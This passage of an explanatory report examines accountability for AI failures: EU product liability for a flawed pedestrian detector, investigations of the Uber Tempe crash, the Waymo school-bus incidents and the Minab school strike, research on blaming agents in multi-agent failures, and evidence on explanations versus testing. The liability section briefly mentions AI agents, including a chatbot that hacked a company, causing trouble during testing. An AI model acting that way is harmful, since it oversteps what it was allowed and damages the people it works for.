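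This removes most of the difficulty for the jogger's family. H, D and T are all part of the product, so the family does not have to separate them. It has to show that the car was probably less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this probably led to the collision. A 30% miss rate in a system meant to prevent collisions would be strong evidence of a defect, and the directive requires courts to consider whether a safety product failed in its purpose.

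The presumptions would help less if the car had only one of the changes. If none of the changes ever helps the detector find someone, 29 of every 30 pedestrians missed by the car with all three are people the original version would have detected. In a car with only H, the figure is one in two, so it is unclear whether the raised cut-off is a likely cause of any particular miss. Even the original version misses 1%, and a court might decide that such a miss isn't a defect. It would hardly be an obvious malfunction like the recitals' example, a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The directive makes causes easier to prove, but judges still have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a detector that can't be perfect.

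Protection may also differ between countries for a while. EU members must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, and five with no public progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Reed Smith also noted that Finland and Sweden planned to word the "excessive difficulties" test less strictly, which could make the presumptions easier to obtain there but may conflict with the directive.

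In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. One Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison makes a stronger case for new rules on a chatbot that hacks a company during testing than on the car, because the revised product rules already cover the car much as they cover the charger. Those rules do not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, and they apply only once a product is on the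 market or in service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, also links the renewed debate to recent incidents in which AI agents caused trouble during testing.

Under the product directive, if the carmaker and the detector's supplier are both liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from either. The carmaker can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party contributed, although a court may reduce the award if the jogger was at fault.

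Once the carmaker has paid, it can seek to recover money from the supplier under national law, which raises the question of shares again. The supplier can escape liability if it proves that the defect in the car came from the carmaker's design or instructions. It would no doubt point to the raised cut-off, and the carmaker would point to the missing images. No measurement can settle how to divide the 17 points that needed all three changes, so the companies may do better to agree on the division in advance. Reed Smith advises companies to review how their contracts allocate responsibility for safety-related software before the new rules take effect.

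## What have investigations of real failures explained?

A court can presume that a defect caused an injury, but an accident investigator has to work out what happened from the surviving evidence. How much the investigator can explain depends heavily on what the system recorded and who can see the records.

### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own automated driving system in the car, a Volvo SUV. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

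The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. The NTSB had unusually good evidence. Uber supplied a record of the objects the system detected, how it classified them, the paths it predicted for them and the actions it planned. One camera had filmed the road and another had filmed the operator. Police obtained records from the video services on the operator's phone, and investigators visited the site at the same time of night as the collision to check how far ahead a driver could see.

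The record shows the system repeatedly changing its classification of the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
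| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and began predicting its movement afresh, usually by treating it as stationary. If the classification lasted, the system also assumed a typical goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. The system therefore kept discarding the evidence that the woman was walking into the car's path, even though it had detected her in plenty of time.

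Uber's engineers had not designed the system to assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The system could still have used the woman's movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, without alerting the operator, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. SMIRK's developers had the same worry about ghost braking. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

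The delay looks like the fatal flaw, but a rough calculation suggests that removing it alone would have achieved little. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. If braking builds up at a rate $j$, the speed after $t$ seconds is

$$v(t) = v_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2$$

The car was travelling at 19.3 m/s, about 43 mph, when the system registered the emergency. Even if braking had started at once, the car would have slowed by less than 4 m/s and hit the woman at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, and the same maximum braking force, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The harm done by the delay therefore depended on the jerk limit, and joint causes often interact in this way.

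Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking switched on, varying how the woman walked across 20 runs. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation got broadly similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

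While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but its records showed no such activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

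The investigators then asked why nobody had stopped the operator from using her phone. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could show operators using their phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. It had no safety division and no manager responsible only for safety. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber knew that people might cross away from crosswalks and trained its operators to expect this, but its software did not properly allow for it.

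The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, followed by the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In its findings, the NTSB treated the software's errors mainly as a risk that Uber should have managed. This makes sense for an experimental system, which everyone expects to make mistakes, but it would be a poor explanation of a crash by a car with no operator.

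The NTSB's report does not adequately explain why the system misclassified the woman. One passage attributes the error to her crossing away from a crosswalk. But the report also describes the system as able to identify pedestrians, and the crosswalk rule as affecting the prediction of her path. Another passage says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated system. The report's account of the software does not say whether the training data included people pushing bicycles at night, or what in the sensor readings led the system to classify her as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

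Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber had made several changes by then, so the simulation doesn't show which of them corrected the classification.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began an evaluation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

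Waymo explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA in December. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

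This is a good contrastive explanation. The older feature had not caused the behaviour before, so the new prediction method explains why the behaviour began that autumn. But the new method caused trouble only because the older feature acted on its predictions. Waymo did not say why the new method produced the bad predictions.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while investigating a rise in incidents. They changed the software so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus. The company installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour.

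Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after 17 November, which they should not have done if Waymo had found and removed the whole cause. By late January, cameras on the Austin school district's buses in Texas had recorded 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026), and a district spokesperson said that they continued after the recall. Waymo maintained that its updates had "meaningfully improved" how its cars behaved around school buses (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026).

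The NTSB opened its own investigation, and its preliminary facts about one incident suggest a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and there was no crash.

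The recall form doesn't explain this incident. On the published facts, the car went ahead because a person gave it a wrong answer, not because it had calculated that it was in the way. A Waymo car could therefore end up passing a school bus in at least two ways, and the November update addressed the one Waymo had described.

It is still unclear why the software needed a remote assistant to answer a question about a bus with strobing red lights and extended stop arms. Waymo and the Austin district had met in December to review data collection on the buses' light patterns, which is weak evidence that recognising the signals was a concern. The preliminary facts also don't show what the assistant could see or why the assistant answered "No". School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised wider concerns about remote assistance.

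The NTSB is also examining a similar incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so the full explanation may not be available until 2027 or later.

### What the continued incidents reveal

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA's summary, *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, states that most of the incidents identified in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. The agency will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents.

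NHTSA's query is not a finding that Waymo's software fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that the company has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March".

Even taken at face value, NHTSA's comparison doesn't show that the fix was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the opening of the query. Suppose that incidents would otherwise have continued at the same weekly rate, and that the fix prevented a share $c$ of them. Most incidents would still have come after the fix if

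$$36(1-c) > 9$$

which is true whenever $c$ is below 0.75. A fix that prevented 70% of incidents would therefore still leave most of them on the wrong side of the date. Better reporting by school districts could have added to the later total too.

If the later incidents had all happened by the end of March, as Waymo's reply might suggest, the result is less favourable to the company. Those incidents would have happened within about 16 school weeks, which would mean the fix prevented less than about 44% of incidents. Whatever Waymo changed around March might then have mattered more than the recall. But a lack of citations doesn't prove there were no incidents, because someone has to report a violation and the police have to act on it.

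The continued incidents show that Waymo had not found and removed every cause. The update may have failed to remove the cause that Waymo identified, or it may have removed that cause and left others. Waymo's logs should help to distinguish these possibilities. If a car passed a bus after November because it had again calculated that it was blocking a priority vehicle, the update failed to remove the identified cause. If the log contains no such calculation, the original explanation may have been correct but incomplete, as seems likely for the January incident.

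If the November update had worked, its success would have been weaker evidence than its failure was, because the update changed several things at once, including other parts of the cars' behaviour around school buses. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o also changed several things at once. A company can test an explanation by making only the change that the explanation implies, then replaying the recorded incidents in simulation before adding anything else.

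### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The relevant evidence would include the intelligence file on the site, the satellite images, what the targeting software displayed, and records of who approved the strike and what warnings they had. The Pentagon presumably has much of this, but almost none of it is public. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali,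 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

The public therefore relies on what officials have told journalists. Erfan, who writes an openly partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. A French summary of the same investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, identifies the AI system as Maven, made by the software company Palantir. Newsweek adds that people ignored warnings. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir denies responsibility and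 says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

The newsletter and the French article both blame AI in their headlines, although their summaries list it as one of several contributing factors. People also quickly fitted the strike into explanations they already had. Within four weeks, a Ukrainian drone developer was describing it as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

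"Over-reliance on AI" could describe several different failures. Maven might have wrongly proposed the school as a target. It might have correctly passed on an old record that listed the site as military. Or analysts might have skipped a check because they trusted the software or had no time. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Each failure needs a different remedy. A better model, for example, would do little about an outdated record.

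Palantir's denial could therefore be true even if the officials are right. If Maven processed an outdated record as its designers intended, Palantir could say the software worked, and the Pentagon could still have relied on it too much. The published accounts don't contain enough detail to settle this.

Even a model's developer may not know what the model did within a larger system. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said that a human makes the final decision. Even if true, this doesn't explain what information the human had or how much time they had to question it.

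### Which agent made the mistake?

Even with complete and readable records, it is hard to find the mistake in a system made of several AI agents. One agent might plan a task, another search the web and a third write code, with each passing messages to the others. If the final answer is wrong, a developer has to find out which agent went wrong and when.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. Their definition is a counterfactual one. Let $C$ be the set of all pairs of an agent $i$ and a step $t$ for which correcting that agent's action at that step would have turned the failure into a success. The responsible pair is the earliest of these:

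$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\in C}\, t$$

Choosing the earliest step is a convention, since a later agent might also have been able to prevent the failure. As with the missed woman with the umbrella, the definition also fails when either of two mistakes alone would have made the answer wrong, because $C$ may then be empty.

The researchers tried three ways of using a language model as the judge. In the first, the model read the whole record at once. In the second, it went through the record step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it judged which half of the record contained the mistake, then repeated this on that half until one step was left.

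The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the exact step where the failure occurred was right only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole record at once tended to work better for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked better for finding the step.

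Later in 2025, Zhu, Hong and colleagues did considerably better in *RAFFLES*. One model proposes which step was at fault, and others check its reasoning over several rounds. On the part of the same dataset from automatically generated agent systems, this method identified both the right agent and the right step more than 43% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the best earlier published result. On hand-designed systems, it did so just over 20% of the time, compared with 8.8%. Today's models may do better still, since both experiments used models from 2025 or before. But an investigator could not rely on a method that is wrong in more than half of its cases.

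The judge's answer is more useful as a hypothesis to test. Developers can correct the suspected step, run the agents again from that point and check whether the task succeeds. They may need several runs, because agents can respond differently each time. For example, if one agent had chosen the setting that damaged a pedestrian detector during conversion, engineers could change the setting and measure the detector again, without having to trust the judge.

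### Why investigators could explain some parts and not others

In Tempe, the NTSB could explain the system's predictions because Uber had recorded each classification and its engineers had written the rules that used it. The system classified the object as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and had no earlier positions to use, so anyone who knows the rules can work out why it predicted that the object would stay still. The rules don't explain why the system classified the object as a bicycle. Waymo's explanation is similarly clear about the rule that made a car move out of the way, but vague about the predictions that triggered the rule.

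A manufacturer can therefore make investigations easier by recording what passes between a model and the ordinary code around it. In SMIRK, this would mean recording the detector's boxes and scores as well as the final braking decision. An investigator could then at least tell whether the detector or a later check had rejected the child.

Human involvement did not always make a failure easier to explain. Investigators could explain the Uber operator's behaviour because a camera and phone records contradicted what she told them. The published facts about the Waymo assistant consist of a question and a one-word answer. For Minab, the public can't tell which decisions people made and which they left to software.

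Access to evidence mattered as much as recording it. Waymo's engineers could examine their own cars' logs and found a plausible cause within weeks, but the school district's cameras supplied much of the evidence that incidents were continuing. Without outside evidence, the public would have had little reason to doubt the company's explanation.

Uber's repairs also show that engineers can sometimes improve a system without knowing why it misclassified an object. They changed the system so that it keeps an object's earlier positions even when the classification changes. If the system now classified a woman as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, it would still have a record of her path across the road. This change would help regardless of what caused the misclassification, but not if the system failed to detect the object at all.

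## Do explanations make systems safer than testing alone?

Uber's engineers repaired their system without knowing why it had misclassified an object, so a developer that tests a system thoroughly might not need to explain it. Researchers in medicine and engineering disagree about this.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should be willing to use an accurate model even if nobody can explain its outputs, because they already treat drugs that way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors use both because patients who take them do better.

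Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't justify a model's decision about an individual patient and may give doctors false comfort. For example, a heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant. A doctor may assume the model responded to the sign of pneumonia. The researchers recommended thorough validation instead, and saw explanations mainly as a tool for developers and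 auditors.

In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) raise a similar worry about regulation. They expect companies to spend heavily on explainable models to reduce their legal risk, even if those models are no more accurate or safe.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that models used for high-stakes decisions should be ones that people can understand. Many safety engineers add that tests can't cover the rare conditions behind the worst accidents, so developers also need to understand how the system works.

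The comparison with drugs only partly supports London's argument. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model may perform differently with a new camera or after a software update. Drug trials are also likely to miss rare harms.

### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose a system fails with probability $r$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it completes $n$ trials without failing is $(1-r)^n$. If this is no more than 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true failure rate is below $r$, and testers can claim so with 95% confidence. They need

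$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, when $r$ is small, $\ln(1-r)$ is about $-r$.

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, the trial shows only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians is much easier to test, because its detector would have to find only about 43 pedestrians in a row to show a miss rate below 7%. But the tests must be independent and resemble real use. Finding the same woman on the same road in 43 images would be little evidence that the detector can find a running child.

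*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the calculation to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Since some deaths are likely, Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die.

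The usual target for a system on a large aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take 3 billion hours, or about 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying without a break. For conventional software, authorities instead rely largely on evidence about how developers designed and checked it, including the traceable requirements of DO-178C. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues point out in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) that existing standards mostly don't fit learned models. A neural network therefore lacks the evidence that aviation uses to make up for the limits of testing.

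Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a car has 1,000 different faults, each of which causes a dangerous error once every 100 million miles on average. Together they cause one every 100,000 miles. After 10 million miles of testing, the developers would have seen only about 95 of the faults. If they fixed all of these, the car would still make a dangerous error about every 110,000 miles.

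Explanation can do better than testing alone if many faults share a cause. For example, once Uber's engineers understood that discarding an object's earlier positions was harmful, they could correct the problem for many kinds of object and for situations that no test had covered.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. If nobody had died, the rule would put the death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which would not quite show that it was lower than the national rate.

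But *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm page, lists two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in that period. In the second, a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo car and another vehicle then struck the rider. A third fatal crash involving a Waymo car followed in August. Nobody has established that a Waymo car caused any of the three deaths.

If both earlier crashes count as failures, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3, and the data show only that the rate is below about 2.3 per 100 million miles. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it covers motorcycles and roads in all weather, while Waymo's figures come from five urban areas, most with little or no snow. We therefore can't yet tell from the mileage whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers.

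The record on serious injuries is far more conclusive, because human drivers are involved in such crashes much more often. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, and the company calculates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas.

An independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage.

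This is strong evidence for London's side. Nobody had to explain how Waymo's perception models work to show that its cars are involved in fewer injuries than human-driven ones. But the evidence came from driving on public roads, so it could not have justified putting the first driverless car on them.

The calculation may also go out of date. The safety engineer Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that it assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo, however, regularly changes its software. A crash rate alone would also not have revealed the school bus fault, because Waymo knew of no collisions linked to it.

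Strigini also stresses that the long waiting times apply when distance driven without an accident is the only evidence. Other evidence could reduce the driving needed, but an explanation can contribute only if it is correct and reveals something about situations the car hasn't met.

### Models that people can read

Rudin recommends avoiding models that need a separate explanation. A readable model might be a short list of if-then rules, a points score that a doctor can add up, or a set of curves like the pneumonia model's. Part of her argument is that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users may not know which.

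She also argues that readable models are often as accurate as less readable ones, or nearly so. The pneumonia study supports this for tables of patient data, so choosing a less readable model for such data would need a good reason.

Images are harder to classify with a readable model. Rudin and colleagues built a classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so it can identify a bird because its head resembles one in a training picture. On a standard set of bird photographs, its accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. But if a similar change raised a pedestrian detector's miss rate from 7% to 10%, it would miss another 30 pedestrians in every 1,000. The readable parts may also be wrong, like many of the concepts that the planner in Motional's car reported.

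People may not catch a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Estimating prices is very different from treating patients, but the result is a reason not to assume that people supervise a model better when they can see how it works.

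### Do explanations help users catch errors?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran one of the most direct tests in medicine. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

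Each clinician was to assess two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model, and three from a version that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows how it changed with AI.

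| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (the figures in the table are rounded), but the improvement was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations may have slightly worsened the harm from the model's bias or removed more than half of it. The trial gives no good reason to rely on explanations to counter bias, though it doesn't rule out that they help.

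Validation would have helped far more than explanations. Replacing the biased model with the standard one improved clinicians' performance by about 14 points, even without explanations. By the same figures, if the biased model had made more than about a fifth of the predictions, clinicians without explanations would have done better on average with no AI.

In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. If a model treats old age as a sign of pneumonia, a doctor would have to work that out from highlighted patches on a few X-rays while also diagnosing the patient.

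Other trials have found similarly small benefits. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. The last increase, about seven of 875 readings, was not statistically significant, and the surgeons may have improved simply because they looked at the scans again.

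The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. Some of these measured opinions instead of accuracy. In one, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as highly understandable and trustworthy. It's hard to know whether this trust makes people safer, because trusting advice helps only when the advice is right.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, even a meaningless explanation would improve clinicians' accuracy if it persuaded them to agree with the AI. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could have different effects.

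Researchers can test whether an explanation's content matters by giving people a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses on their own, then with the AI's suggested dose, and finally with a false explanation as well. The researchers created the false explanations by shuffling which patient features went with which contributions, and didn't tell the clinicians. If false explanations raise confidence as much as real ones, clinicians aren't using the explanations to check the advice. The test covered only ten cases, but larger trials could use the same design.

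Evidence from driving is more limited. Motional's display could correct a safety driver's wrong guess about why the car had stopped, but a few runs on a closed course can't show whether such displays prevent crashes. A driver on a busy road would also have less time to read them.

### How developers find irrelevant cues

Developers are in a better position than doctors to use explanations because they can study thousands of outputs, change the inputs, retrain the model and test it again. A mistaken explanation may waste an engineer's time, but it could lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment.

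Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues published a well-known example in 2019. An image classifier recognised horses well in a standard test, but heat maps showed that for some pictures it was responding to a source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

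The test set had not revealed the problem because its pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags. A larger test set from that collection would have had the same weakness. The explanation revealed the problem, and the altered pictures confirmed it.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The models did very well on X-rays from familiar sources but much worse on those from other hospitals. Explanations suggested that the models relied partly on text markers and other features outside the lungs, which differed between the collections of COVID-19 and other X-rays. Testing on X-rays from other hospitals was enough to show that the models were unsafe to use, but the explanations helped show what was wrong with the data.

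Such successes may give too favourable an impression, because researchers are more likely to publish a striking discovery than an uninformative heat map. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several explanation methods on models they had trained to rely on irrelevant cues. The methods were mostly ineffective when the user didn't already know what cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A model may therefore rely on an irrelevant cue even when its explanations look normal.

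EASA's guidance lists three aims for explanations to end users such as pilots: building trust, anticipating what the AI will do and understanding its decisions. The evidence from medicine suggests caution about the first, since pilots could come to trust a system more without getting better at noticing when it is wrong.

Martens and colleagues likewise list increasing acceptance of AI and revealing faulty reasoning as separate purposes of explanations. A company can increase acceptance without making its system safer, so a survey showing that users like its explanations is not evidence that the system is safe.

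### Does confidence in performance have to come first?

EASA considers explainability impractical without confidence in a model's performance, which seems right for pilots and doctors. If a model is often wrong, a faithful explanation of how it reached an answer gives them little reason to act on that answer, and Jabbour's trial suggests that they can't rely on the explanation to reveal the error.

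The order of testing and explanation is less clear for developers. The horse classifier had performed well in its test, but the explanation showed that confidence in this result was misplaced. Under EASA's guidance, explanation methods are also expected to support learning assurance as well as depend on it. In practice, developers need to go back and forth between testing and explanation.

For example, suppose SMIRK's detector misses 32% of children, as in the invented model of its scores, and an explanation leads an engineer to suspect that it has trouble with small figures. If the engineer tested it on eight varied images of children, there would be a 95% chance of at least one miss. If one pedestrian in 100 were a child, a random sample would need about 800 pedestrians to include eight children. The few extra misses would be easy to overlook among the 56 or so expected at a 7% miss rate.

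If the engineer's suspicion is wrong, the company has wasted only eight test images. Even an unreliable explanation can be useful, as long as developers use it to choose tests and not to replace them.

Targeted tests still can't show that a large network will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They cover only the faults that someone has thought of, and no current explanation method can rule out the rest. In response, EASA's 2024 guidance initially excludes models trained on labelled examples from components at the two most critical levels, partly because it doesn't yet include methods for meeting some of its objectives at those levels. It initially limits models that learn without labels to a much lower level of criticality.

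## What can be offered when no full explanation exists?

A manufacturer that can't fully explain its detector can still keep records that let an investigator reconstruct a particular output. It can also write a safety case, which sets out before the car goes on sale why the manufacturer believes the car is safe enough to use. The manufacturer could do both well and still not know how the parameters turned the image of the child into a score of 0.41.

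### Reconstructing one output

An investigator needs six kinds of record to rerun the detector exactly as it ran in the car and to find out how it came to work that way. For each kind, the table shows the question about the missed child that nobody could answer without it.

| Missing record | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|
| Model version | Was the car running the detector that the authority approved, or a later update? |
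| Data version | Did the training images include any children? |
| Settings | Was the cut-off still 0.448 on the day of the crash? |
| Software versions | Did converting the network for the car's chip lower the child's score? |
| Inputs | Would the detector have found an adult in the same spot? |
| Human actions | Did the driver brake, and who approved the three adult figures? |

Some of these records take up little space. SMIRK's 7.5 million parameters occupy about 30 megabytes at four bytes each, so a manufacturer could easily keep every version it has released. Training images need far more space, and if they show real people, privacy law may require the company to delete some of them.

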